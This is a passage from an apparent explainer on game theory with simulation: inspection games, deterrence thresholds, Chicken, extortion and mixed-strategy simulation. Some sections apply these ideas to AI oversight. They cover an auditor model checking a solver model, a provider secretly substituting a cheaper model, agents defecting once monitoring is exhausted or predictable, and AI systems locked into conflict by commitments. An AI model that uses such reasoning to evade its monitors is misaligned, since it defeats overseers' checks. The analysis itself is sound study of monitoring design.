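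An enforcer who only wanted to deter theft while spending as little as possible would mostly have monitored less when the sanction was higher. By the threshold formula, a sanction of 700 requires detection of at least 1,500/2,200, or 68%, while a sanction of 1,900 requires only 44%. But this was not a clean test of the inspection game, because recovered points went to the charity and not to the enforcer, who had to care about the charity to spend anything. Potential takers' average estimates of the chance of detection were nearly the same at every sanction level, so the extra monitoring at higher sanctions did not change what they expected.

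The standard prediction also depends on who receives the fine. If Alice cannot commit and Bobble must pay her $100,000 when caught defecting, a simulation that finds a defection is worth 200 to her instead of 100, so Bobble defects only 7/200 = 3.5% of the time. If Alice must instead pay Bobble a $10,000 bonus whenever a simulation shows that it was honest, simulating becomes less attractive, and Bobble's defection rate rises to 17/110, or about 15%. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports an experiment comparing such fines and bonuses. Its standard analysis predicts that fines deter violations and bonuses encourage them, and in the experiment fines did deter violations.

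*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to a pair of language models, a solver that writes code and an auditor that looks for bugs. In equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often, and how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's rewards. The paper therefore uses a third program to adjust both models' rewards during training. In a single training run with a small, seven-billion-parameter model, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 60%. The share fell partly because the solver declined more tasks, mostly ones it would have got wrong. The run is evidence that adjustable rewards can help, but it did not separately test whether penalties reduce auditing.

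### Public odds and a private coin

Alice's commitment works only if Bobble can read the probability in her program but cannot find out how the coin lands. If Bobble knew the result, it would cooperate when the program was going to simulate and defect when it was not. At a rate of 5/6, Alice would then get 18 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6, or about −1.7, and would do better to walk out. The less often a program simulates, the more its owner loses if the opponent learns the result. With the harshest punishment in the table and a rate of 1/10, Alice would get −88.2.

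A player in an open-source game can't make this threat by choosing between programs at random before submitting one. In an ordinary game, a player can mix two strategies by flipping a coin in private and playing whichever strategy it selects. Suppose Alice does the same with programs, submitting one that always simulates with probability 5/6 and one that never simulates with probability 1/6. Bobble's program reads the one she submitted and defects if it contains no simulation, so her earlier coin flip doesn't deter that defection. Alice has to submit a single program that flips the coin while it runs, either after Bobble's choice is fixed or at the same moment.

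The coin needs a source of randomness that Bobble can neither read nor reproduce, and an ordinary random-number function may not provide one. Most of these functions apply a fixed formula to a starting number called a seed. If the seed is in the source code, or if Bobble can guess it from the time, Bobble's program can run the same formula and learn the result in advance.

Von Stengel describes the same arrangement for human inspectors, with a roulette wheel that spins while the other side is making its choice and decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. A reader of Alice's program can see this probability in the code, but without code it is difficult to verify. If an inspector promises to check 83% of the time and then does not check, nobody can tell from that one occasion whether the promise was honest.

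Alice gains nothing by hiding the probability as well. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that when an audit rate is secret, people respond to the rate they believe in, so if they underestimate it, the auditor pays for deterrence that does not happen. Secrecy would help Alice if Bobble overestimated the rate, but she has no reliable way to cause that in a single play. The flat estimates in the experiment by Friehe and colleagues also suggest that people do not infer a hidden rate from the size of the penalty.

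A limited supply of simulations can also let the opponent learn whether the program will simulate. In von Stengel's main model, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the potential violator can count the inspections used. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the penalty for a detected violation is as large as the reward for a successful one. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. A violation in the first period earns the violator 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the reward on average. Waiting is worth the same, because with probability 1/3 the inspection has already been used and a violation in the second period can't be detected.

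An inspector who commits to this schedule gets full compliance while inspections remain and violations in every period after they run out. So if Alice's program can run only ten simulations and Bobble can see when it has run the last one, Bobble is no longer deterred after that. A program that decides independently at random in each round whether to simulate, with no limit on the total number of simulations, does not have this problem.

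### Why there may be no best contract

No level of severity is best for Alice, because harsher retaliation always lets her simulate less often and save a little more. If a detected defector's payoff were −11,100, for example, she could simulate once in 90 plays and spend about $78 on average. But she can never stop simulating completely, because a program that never simulates deters nobody.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) covers a version of this problem with rewards instead of punishments. In it, users pay a provider to answer questions or write code with a language model. The user cannot see which model the provider used, so the provider is tempted to use a cheaper one. A careful evaluation would reveal the quality of the work, but it costs money.

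In one of their examples, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the user, bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing, and an inspection that distinguishes them costs 1. If the user inspects every time and pays 1 for good work, the user keeps 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The user could instead commit to inspecting one time in ten, paying 10 if the inspection shows good work and nothing otherwise. The provider still expects to receive 1 for good work, but inspections cost the user only 0.1 on average, so the user keeps 0.9. With one inspection in a hundred and a payment of 100, the user keeps 0.99. The user can get as close to 1 as they like without reaching it.

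Saig and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a user can commit to random inspections that cost something and the best contract would require them. They consider the resulting contracts impractical, because the payments would exceed any real budget and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse them. They also prove that a best contract exists if an inspection can only reduce the provider's pay. One also exists if the user cannot commit to an inspection rate, and so must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, as Alice was without her program.

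The second restriction makes high stakes expensive. In the example, an inspection rate of 1/10 would require the user to pay 10 for every piece of work and take the money back only after finding bad work. With an inspection rate of p, the user would keep 2 − 1/p − p, which is never more than zero, the amount they keep by inspecting every time. Saig and colleagues show that random inspection helps in some other cases, even under these restrictions.

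Rewarding Bobble for honesty would be a bad choice for Alice, although economists who study insurance and income tax had already concluded that a principal who can commit should often check claims at random and reward people whose claims turn out to be true. If her program paid Bobble a $10,000 bonus whenever a simulation showed it to be honest, the threshold would fall only from 83% to 78%, and her average bill would rise from $5,833 to about $13,300. The bill would rise because an honest Bobble collects the bonus in most plays, whereas it never triggers the punishment. Rewards work better when the principal owes the money anyway and can shift it towards the people it checks, as the user does in the contract with random inspections.

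### When the simulation makes a mistake

The obvious objection to a punishment of −1,100 is that it will eventually fall on someone who did nothing wrong. This is Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main argument against relying on severity. In their model, an institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations chooses the highest penalty the law allows and as little detection as possible, while a planner who counts the harm to honest applicants chooses a lower penalty and more detection.

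The error rate matters a lot in the trust game. Suppose each simulation of an honest assistant falsely reports a defection with probability α, while real defections are always detected (a simulation can also miss them, which raises separate problems). False alarms make honesty less attractive, so the threshold rises slightly, to g/(g + (1 − α)l). Each simulation costs 7, and each false alarm costs Alice her 25 and Bobble l. The table gives the two players' combined average loss, in thousands of dollars, when Alice simulates at the threshold and Bobble is honest.

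| Payoff of a detected defector | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| −100 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| −1,100 | 1.9 | 13.4 |

With 1% false alarms, the harshest punishment still produces the smallest total loss, because the program uses it so rarely. The ranking reverses once the error rate passes about 6%. The risk of mistakes is therefore a good objection to harsh punishment only if mistakes are common or if one large loss does more harm than several small losses that add up to the same amount.

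The second condition seems likely to hold in many real cases. In the table, a loss of $1,125,000 counts as 45 times as bad as a loss of $25,000, but the larger loss might bankrupt a small company and put its employees out of work. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that harm grows faster than the penalty, in which case there is a best penalty. In the version they solve, that penalty does not depend on how much a cheat stands to gain, so when the potential gain grows, the planner should check more often and leave the penalty unchanged.

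The totals also don't show how the losses are divided. With 1% false alarms, moving from the mildest punishment to the harshest cuts Alice's average loss from about $6,100 to $700 but raises an honest Bobble's from about $200 to $1,100. Alice writes the program, so she has a strong reason to choose the harshest punishment, though Bobble can refuse to deal with her. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, an honest Bobble facing that punishment would lose about $27,000 on average, more than the $25,000 it earns, and would stay away. Milder errors need not prevent a deal. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) argue in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing an inspection procedure in advance still leads to legal behaviour even when false alarms are possible.

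Suppose again that 3% of Bobble's assistants would take the money because of a fault Bobble does not know about. Punishment cannot deter a fault, so only a simulation protects Alice from it. A faulty assistant gets through in 0.5% of plays if she simulates five times in six, and in 2.7% if she simulates one time in ten. Simulating less still saves her money at this fault rate, since her fees fall by about $5,100 per play and her losses to faults rise by $2,200. But if more than 7% of assistants were faulty, a simulation would be worth more than its $7,000 fee whatever Bobble intended, and Alice should simulate every time, however harsh her retaliation.

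## Who gains and who loses when simulation becomes available?

Simulation helped both Alice and Bobble, who had no deal without it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players in a class of games, and give examples outside that class where it helps only one player or hurts both.

### Trust games in general

Suppose the simulated player could commit to an action, knowing that the simulator would see it and make her best reply. The base game is a generalised trust game if every outcome that can arise this way is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the base game. Alice and Bobble's game is an example, because if Bobble could commit, it would cooperate, Alice would trust it, and both would get 25 instead of 0.

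The Prisoner's Dilemma does not qualify, because Alice's best reply to any commitment by Bob is to defect. So Bob commits to defecting, and both get 1 as before.

In a generalised trust game, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, making simulation available adds an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium of the base game. The theorem assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies, the other player is indifferent between them. The proof builds this equilibrium from the same parts as in the trust game, a baseline for each player and a deviation. The simulated player's baseline is the action it would commit to, and the simulator's baseline is her best reply to that action.

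A tempting deviation must exist. The two baselines cannot form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, because they would then have to be strictly better than themselves. The simulator is already making her best reply, so the simulated player must be able to gain by switching. That player gains only when she doesn't simulate, because the baseline is the simulated player's best choice when she does. The simulator therefore simulates at the deterrence threshold, g/(g + l). If there are several tempting deviations, the rate must be high enough to deter the one with the largest gain relative to its loss.

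Bobble defects at a rate of c/100. In general, the deviation rate is c/h, where h is how much the simulator loses by missing a deviation instead of playing her best reply to it. As the fee c falls towards zero, deviations become rare, and both players' payoffs approach what they would get under commitment. Both players do better under commitment than in any equilibrium without simulation, so they also do better in the new equilibrium once c is small enough.

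The construction changes if the simulated player has several equally good commitments that need different replies. In a variant of the trust game, Bobble can cooperate in two ways, Alice can trust in two ways, and each loses 999 if their choices don't match. Bobble can choose between its two ways at random, so Alice has to simulate every time to find out which it chose. Because she always has this reason to simulate, honest behaviour is stable. At a fee of 7, Bobble never defects and Alice gets 25 − 7 = 18, compared with 16.25 in the original game.

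### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, access to simulation cannot make the simulator worse off, because she can always ignore it and play as she did before. The other player cannot gain, because his loss equals her net gain plus any simulation fees she pays.

Suppose Bob picks a number from 1 to 10 and Alice tries to guess it. He pays her 1 if she is right, and she pays him 1 if she is wrong. Without simulation, she wins one time in ten and loses 0.8 on average. If she can simulate Bob, she always wins, so simulation is worth 1.8 to her and she will buy it every time at any lower fee. At a fee of 1.5, her average result improves by 0.3, from −0.8 to −0.5, while Bob's falls by 1.8, from 0.8 to −1. The difference is the 1.5 fee, which goes to the programmer.

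### Giving the other player the first move

Outside zero-sum games, the simulator can lose too. Kovařík and colleagues call the following example the commitment game. Alice, who can simulate, chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice: down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by playing left whatever Alice does, so she plays down, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. He would prefer to commit to playing right, because Alice would then play up and he would get 2. Without simulation he cannot do this, because she cannot see his choice.

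With simulation, there is a second equilibrium, in which Bob usually plays right. Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays up. Playing left would earn Bob 3 if she doesn't simulate and 1 if she does, which averages to the 2 he gets from playing right. He plays left with probability c/2, just often enough to make simulating worth the fee c. Alice's payoff is 1 − c/2, less than half of her original 2. This equilibrium exists for fees up to 2/3.

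The original equilibrium also survives at any fee of zero or more, so Alice's loss is possible but not certain. But when simulation is free, the original equilibrium is fragile. If Bob might play right by mistake, Alice might as well simulate, and if she always simulates, Bob prefers to play right on purpose. If somebody pays her to simulate, the original equilibrium disappears.

The two firms that chose between normal and high output are in the same position. If the follower can look at the leader's output but doesn't have to, there is an equilibrium in which the follower's profit falls from 6 to just over 2.

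Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people recognise that having information can hurt them. Two players each demanded part of 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands totalled more than 100. If the second player sees the first one's demand, the first can ask for 99, and the second does best to take the remaining point. If the second player openly refuses to look, an even split is the obvious outcome. The refusal has to be open because a secret one cannot change what the first player demands.

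In the experiment, each participant played 15 rounds. When the first player could see whether the second had refused to look, the share of second players who refused rose from under 40% at the start to over 85% by the end. When the decision was secret, only 18% refused on average. Many people therefore began by accepting free information that in theory would harm them, and needed practice to turn it down.

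Programs have an advantage here because a reader can check that a program contains no simulation. But the reader cannot tell from the code whether its owner privately ran the opponent's program before writing their own. Alice's refusal to look is convincing only if she had no access to Bob's program until she submitted hers.

### Chicken and threats

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 0 each, and if neither does, they crash and get −10 each. The game has two pure equilibria, one in which Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, and one with the roles reversed.

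If somebody pays Alice to simulate, only the equilibrium that favours Bob remains. He goes straight, she sees this, and her best reply is to swerve. Kokotajlo describes this weakness more generally in *The Commitment Races problem*. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its choices gives way to any commitment it learns about, so its opponents benefit from committing before it does. Who commits first in this sense depends on what each side knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time.

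Both sides then have a reason to commit early, while they still know little about each other, and in Chicken this can end in a crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish unfair demands but define fairness slightly differently. When they meet, their commitments lock them into a war. He calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and the essay contains no formal model, but as in the simulation game, a player who best-responds to a committed opponent gives way.

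Kovařík and colleagues point out that whether subsidised simulation hurts the simulator also depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Suppose two friends, Alice and Bob, want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they end up apart. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two times in three, so they often miss each other and get only 2/3 on average. If Alice simulates Bob, he picks his favourite and she follows him, which gives her 1. This is better for her than the mixed equilibrium but worse than the 2 she would get if they had settled on her favourite.

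In a stag hunt, both players can gain from simulation. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each may settle for a hare if they doubt that the other will come. If one hunter is sure to simulate the other, the second hunter can go after the stag and count on being joined.

At a positive fee, Alice can simulate some of the time in Chicken and still keep the upper hand. Suppose she simulates with probability s, makes her best reply to what she sees, and otherwise goes straight. Bob gets −1 by swerving, whether or not she looks. If he goes straight, he gets 1 when she looks and −10 when she does not, so going straight does not pay as long as

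s − 10(1 − s) ≤ −1, which means s ≤ 9/11.

For fees up to 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which Alice simulates at this rate, about 82%, and Bob swerves with probability 1 − c/9.

If Alice can fix her simulation rate in a program that Bob reads before choosing, she can set it at 80%, and swerving is then strictly better for him. She has a reason to simulate only because some opponents may go straight regardless, perhaps because of a fault or because they committed without reading her code. A program that always goes straight crashes into all of these opponents and gets −10 each time. One that simulates 80% of the time crashes into a fifth of them and gets −2.8 on average. The simulations cost 0.8c per play, so they are worthwhile if more than c/9 of her opponents are stubborn.

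The same calculation applies to extortion. Suppose Bob can submit a program that destroys property worth 30 to Alice unless she pays him 10, and that carrying out the threat costs him 5. Because an announced threat could be a bluff, Alice's program pays only if it simulates Bob's program and finds that the threat is real. If it simulates with probability s, threatening her earns Bob 10s − 5(1 − s) on average, which is negative when s is less than 1/3. Bob then has no reason to threaten her, but she would lose 30 if he did so anyway and her program didn't simulate his.

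In the trust game, by contrast, Alice has to simulate at least five times in six to deter theft. In Chicken and under extortion the threshold is a maximum instead, because the games differ in how the other player would act if he knew she was simulating him. Bobble would cooperate in the trust game, which Alice wants, but the other driver in Chicken would go straight. A program that always simulates and makes its best reply is well protected against theft but easy to extort.

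### When cooperation depends on a secret

Simulation can also destroy cooperation that would have worked without it. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice invites Bob to join a start-up. If he accepts, the business succeeds and each gets 100. Bob puts the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password, and Alice can try to guess it. If she guesses right, she gets 200 and he gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to prison and gets −999, while he gets 123.

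Without simulation, Alice would be foolish to guess Bob's password, since there are 456,976 possibilities, so Bob can safely accept. With pure-strategy simulation, she can learn the password he will choose and steal the money. The theft is worth an extra 100 to her, so she would rather simulate than leave the account alone if the fee is below 100.

Kovařík and colleagues conclude that Bob would expect this and refuse to join. If simulation has a positive fee, he cannot always refuse, because Alice would then have nothing to steal and would stop paying for simulations. If refusing leaves both players with 0, then in equilibrium Bob accepts with probability c/100 and Alice simulates with probability 10/11. On average, Bob gets 0 and Alice gets c, so she benefits from a higher fee while it is below 100. At a fee of 10, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 0, instead of 100 each. Once the fee reaches 100,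 stealing is no longer profitable and the start-up can go ahead.

Simulation does harm here because it reveals too much. If Alice could learn only that Bob chooses his password at random, the password would remain secret.

### When a moderate fee is best

The last example combines the need for trust with the need for privacy. Either player can walk out, which leaves both with 0. Otherwise Bob chooses between the start-up game with the password and a guessing game. The guessing game is like the earlier one, but with so many numbers that Alice has almost no chance of guessing right without simulation. She loses 150 to Bob if she guesses wrong and wins 150 from him if she guesses right.

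If simulation costs too much to use, Alice walks out because Bob would choose the guessing game. Bob walks out if simulation is free, since Alice would win the guessing game and steal from the start-up. An intermediate cost can be low enough for simulation to protect Alice in the guessing game, but too high for her to simulate just to steal from Bob.

At a fee of 101, for example, there is an equilibrium in which Alice simulates about 26% of the time and otherwise trusts Bob. He nearly always chooses the start-up and picks the guessing game with probability 1/200. (The published solution gives 1/400, which does not follow from the stated payoffs.) When Alice simulates, she usually finds a password and, having already paid the fee, steals the money. Even so, both players do far better than by walking out. The table shows the average payoffs in the best equilibrium at each fee.

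| Simulation cost c | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 101 | 98.75 | 71 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 71 |
| above 180 | 0 | 0 |

Alice wants a fee just above 100, while Bob is equally happy with any fee from there up to 180. His indifference illustrates the general result that the simulated player's payoff along an equilibrium stays constant between breakpoints.

Bob would also gain if he could lose more in the guessing game. If he could lose 1,000 instead of 150, Alice would need to simulate only about 5% of the time to keep him from choosing that game. She would then rob him less often, and his average payoff would rise to about 95.

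### How hard it is to tell in advance

Kovařík and colleagues recommend working out whether simulation is likely to help before introducing it or changing its fee. How hard this is depends on the payoffs. If the payoffs contain no coincidences and the fee is below the first breakpoint above zero, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

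This is fast because every equilibrium with simulation consists of a baseline for each player and one deviation. Each action belongs to at most one suitable pair of baselines, and each pair has at most two candidate deviations. In a game with 100 actions per player, the table has 10,000 cells, but at most 200 combinations need checking.

Games that unfold in stages often do contain coincidences in their payoffs. When Alice walks out on Bobble, for instance, both get 0 whatever Bobble had planned. With such payoffs, a game with cheap simulation can be as hard to solve as any two-player game. To prove this, Kovařík and colleagues place an arbitrary game inside a trust game, so that the players face it only if one trusts and the other defects. Finding the simulation equilibria of the larger game would also solve the arbitrary one, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all games.

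It is also hard to answer the narrower question of whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium they had before. This problem is co-NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it quickly for every game unless P = NP, which is an open question. The difficulty comes from having to compare the new equilibrium with all the old ones. In the proof, simulation leads to an outcome that gives the simulator a fixed payoff. This is an improvement only if no equilibrium of the original game gives her more, which is already known to be hard to check.

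These results describe the worst case as games grow larger. They are no obstacle in a game as small as Alice and Bobble's, which has only three rows and two columns even with simulation included.

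## What if simulation reveals the opponent's probabilities but not its actual move?

Alice's programmer could find out exactly what Bobble's assistant would do, but this may be impossible if the assistant uses unpredictable random numbers from a physical source, such as a quantum random-number generator. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík and colleagues) studies what mixed-strategy simulation can achieve in such cases. Bob submits a robot, which can be any program, to play for him, and Alice can pay a fee c to learn the robot's probabilities.

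A player who pays to simulate the robot learns everything about its code except the robot's actual move. In the model in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, each program gets only a belief about which program its opponent submitted.

### One random robot or a random choice of robots

Suppose Bob plays rock-paper-scissors through a robot that picks one of the three moves at random. Alice learns from mixed-strategy simulation that each move has a probability of one third, which doesn't help her. Now suppose Bob has three robots, one for each move, and picks one at random to submit. His overall probabilities are the same, but simulation now reveals his move, so Alice wins every time she simulates.

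With pure-strategy simulation, Alice would win in both cases. With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob can protect himself by leaving the coin flip to the robot. For the same reason, Alice's program had to flip its coin while it ran.

Alice will pay for mixed-strategy simulation only if she is unsure which robot Bob has submitted. If he always submits the same one, she already knows its probabilities in equilibrium and would learn nothing by simulating it. Every equilibrium of the base game therefore remains an equilibrium at any positive fee. Under pure-strategy simulation, by contrast, simulation at a low fee removed the equilibria in which Bob chose a café at random.

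### Why Alice never recovers the fee

In the paper's version of the trust game, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which he can use to make a $40,000 profit. Simulation costs $2,000. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With pure-strategy simulation, this game works like the one with Bobble. Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bob defects 2% of the time. Alice earns 17.6 and Bob earns 20.

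With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob can do better than submitting a fully cooperative robot. If his robot cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will still trust it after simulating it, because trusting earns her 20 × 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = 18.8 on average and walking out earns her nothing. Bob gains from the occasional defection, so he has a reason to lower the cooperation rate further.

At a cooperation rate of 85%, trusting earns Alice exactly 2, which just covers the fee. But Bob doesn't have to stop there, because by the time Alice is deciding whether to trust the robot, she has already paid the fee and can't get it back. If the robot cooperates with probability p, she trusts it as long as

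20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ 100/120, or 83.3%.

Bob has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time, since Alice would also trust one that cooperates exactly 83.3% of the time, which is better for him. If the robot cooperates less often than that, Alice walks out after simulating it. In both cases she gets 0, not counting the $2,000 she spent on the simulation, so she never simulates. Without simulation, Bob always defects and Alice walks out.

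Reducing the fee does not solve the problem. Even if simulation were free and Alice always used it, Bob would submit the 83.3% robot. He would earn 20 × 5/6 + 100 × 1/6 = 33.3 on average, and Alice would earn nothing. Free pure-strategy simulation would give each of them 20.

### Opponents who see the first move

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever Alice moves first and Bob's robot sees her move before it replies. The trust game is an example because Bob's action matters only if Alice trusts him. The theorem assumes that Bob uses only Pareto-optimal replies, meaning he never picks a reply when another would leave both players better off. Among the replies he might use, any that is better for him is therefore worse for Alice.

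A robot that sees Alice's move can reply differently to each one. Bob can pick a move he wants Alice to make and have the robot reply to it so that she gets only what she could have guaranteed herself without simulating. The robot replies to all her other moves as harshly as possible. If Alice simulates this robot, she gets at most her guaranteed payoff minus the fee. Mixed-strategy simulation therefore never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to those of the base game.

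### Partial trust

The result changes if Alice has a third option that the robot can't distinguish from full trust. For example, she could secretly register her business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. This would halve the profits but make the money much harder to steal.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Trust partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
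| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Full trust is better for Alice than partial trust if the extra 10 she gets from cooperation outweighs the extra 75 she loses to defection. This requires 10p ≥ 75(1 − p), so the robot must cooperate at least 75/85, or 88.2%, of the time. Partial trust is better than walking out if 10p ≥ 25(1 − p), which means a rate of at least 71.4%. (The paper prints the cut-offs for full trust in the two games as 83.5% and 88.3%.)

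Within each range, Bob does best with the lowest cooperation rate. The payoffs below are those after a simulation, before Alice pays the fee.

| Robot's cooperation rate | Alice's best reply | Bob's best rate in this range | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% or more | Trust fully | 88.2% | 5.9 | 29.4 |
| 71.4% to 88.2% | Trust partially | 71.4% | 0 | 14.3 |
| Below 71.4% | Walk out | 0% | 0 | 0 |

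The 88.2% robot leaves Alice with a profit of about $5,900, which can pay for simulations. But if Bob always submitted it, she would have no reason to simulate. So in equilibrium, he sometimes submits a robot that always defects instead. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially.

Let r be the probability that Bob submits the defecting robot. If Alice simulates it, she walks out and saves the 25 she would have lost through partial trust. If she simulates the 88.2% robot, she gains nothing, since full and partial trust are equally good against it. She is therefore indifferent about simulating when 25r = 2, which gives r = 0.08.

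Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. The defecting robot earns Bob 25 if she doesn't simulate and nothing if she does. The 88.2% robot earns him 29.4 if she simulates, because she then trusts it fully, and 11.8 otherwise. He is indifferent when

25(1 − s) = 29.4s + 11.8(1 − s), which gives s = 9/29, or about 31%.

Alice's average payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2. Without simulation, both would get 0. Neither can do better by switching strategies. If Alice trusted fully without simulating, she would lose 2.6 on average, because the two robots together cooperate only 81% of the time, and walking out would earn her nothing. A 71.4% robot would earn Bob 14.3 whether or not Alice simulated it, and a fully cooperative one would earn him about 13.1.

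As in the other simulation games, the fee affects Bob's behaviour but not Alice's. He submits the defecting robot with probability c/25, and she earns (100 − 21c)/17, so this equilibrium exists for fees up to about $4,760.

### Why graded responses work

Bob lowers his robot's cooperation rate until Alice is about to switch to her next-best option. In the original trust game, that option is walking out, so she ends up with the payoff she would get by walking out. If she can also trust partially, that option is still profitable for her when she switches to it, so Bob has to leave her a profit to keep her full trust. Small amounts of defection that would go unpunished if she could only trust fully or walk out now reduce his payoff.

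The intermediate option has to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. In the example, partial trust risks 25 to gain 10, while full trust risks 100 to gain 20. Lending Bob half the money would not help, because Alice would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as full trust. She would switch from the full loan to the half loan at 83.3%, the same point at which she would be willing to walk out.

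Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation helps both players in any partial-trust game with such an option if the fee is low and Bob gains enough from full trust. If he gained too little, he would prefer to use a robot that defects more often and accept only partial trust.

They don't ask how much Alice would gain from more levels of trust, but the same method can answer this for one extra level. Suppose she can also trust cautiously. Both players then get 15 if Bob cooperates, but if he defects, she gets −50 and he gets 50. With this option, she stops trusting fully when the cooperation rate falls below 50/55, or 90.9%. In equilibrium, she simulates 7/13 of the time and otherwise trusts cautiously, and Bob submits the defecting robot 4% of the time.

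| Alice's options apart from walking out | Lowest rate at which she trusts fully | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 83.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Full and partial trust | 88.2% | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| Full, cautious and partial trust | 90.9% | 6.7 | 23.1 |

Both players benefit from the finer scale, but only if the robot can't see how much Alice trusts it. Otherwise, Bob could submit a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time under full trust and always defects under anything less, and Alice would again gain nothing from simulating it.

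### When Alice also needs to know where Bob is

Mixed-strategy simulation is also useful if Alice has another reason to simulate Bob's robot. In the example of the two friends who want to spend the evening together, each values their own favourite event at 2 and the other's at 1. With a small simulation fee c, there is an equilibrium in which Alice simulates the robot half the time and otherwise goes to her favourite, while Bob sends the robot to his favourite with probability c and to hers otherwise. Alice gets 2(1 − c) and Bob gets 1, whereas each gets only 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium without simulation. They could do just as well without simulation, though, by agreeing on Alice's favourite in advance.

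When players face problems of both coordination and trust, simulation can achieve something that is otherwise impossible. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, each player either chooses one of two places to do business, which we can think of as trading platforms, or stays out. Staying out gives a player 1, and choosing a platform where the other doesn't show up gives 0. If they meet, they play a trust game. Cooperation gives each of them 20, and a successful defection gives Alice −99 and Bob 40. If Alice walks out, Bob gets −99, while she gets 9 on the first platform and 10 on the second.

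Without simulation, Bob would defect if they met, so Alice would walk out and leave him with −99. Both therefore stay out and get 1.

With simulation, Bob can submit a robot that cooperates just often enough to keep Alice from walking out, which is 90.8% of the time on the first platform and 91.6% on the second. Alice then gets what she would get by walking out, 9 on the first platform and 10 on the second. Bob gets 21.8 on the first and 21.7 on the second, so he slightly prefers the first platform, while Alice prefers the second.

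In equilibrium, Bob usually submits a robot that goes to the second platform, but with probability c/9 he submits one that goes to the first. Alice simulates with probability 129/130 and otherwise goes to the second platform without simulating. (The published figure of 129/259 comes from mistaking this probability for odds.) At a fee of 1, Alice's average payoff is 8.9 and Bob's is 21.7.

The robots still cooperate only as often as they must, so Alice gains nothing by checking whether she can trust them, as in the original trust game. She simulates anyway because she needs to know which platform to choose, and the simulation also shows her the robot's cooperation rate. Bob knows he would almost certainly lose 99 by submitting a defecting robot, so he doesn't submit one.

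Kovařík and colleagues note that this equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose the first platform a little too often, Alice would start simulating every time, and Bob would then always choose his favourite platform. With nothing left to find out, Alice would stop simulating, Bob would be tempted to defect, and both would go back to staying out. The partial-trust equilibrium does not have this weakness.

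### Keeping the password secret

Learning less can also be an advantage. In the start-up game, Bob's password stays secret if Alice can use only mixed-strategy simulation.

Kovařík and colleagues use this to build a game in which the weaker kind of simulation helps both players and the stronger kind does not. They start with the partial-trust game and let either player refuse to take part, which leaves both with −200. If both take part, Bob has to protect his gains with one of three passwords. Let x be the amount by which his payoff exceeds −200. If Alice guesses the password, she takes x + 1 from him. If she guesses wrong, she loses 2(x + 1).

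Against a random password, a guess earns her

(x + 1)/3 − 2/3 × 2(x + 1) = −(x + 1)

on average, so she doesn't try. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't change this, and the players can earn 3.4 and 17.2 at a fee of 2, as before. With cheap pure-strategy simulation, Alice would learn the password, and Bob would end up with −201. He would therefore nearly always refuse to take part, and both would do far worse than the 0 they get without any simulation.

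In the simple trust game, by contrast, both players profit under pure-strategy simulation and gain nothing under mixed-strategy simulation. So a designer who can choose how much a simulation reveals needs to know whether the simulated player is more likely to hide a defection or to have an honest reason to keep its move secret.

### Deciding whether it will help

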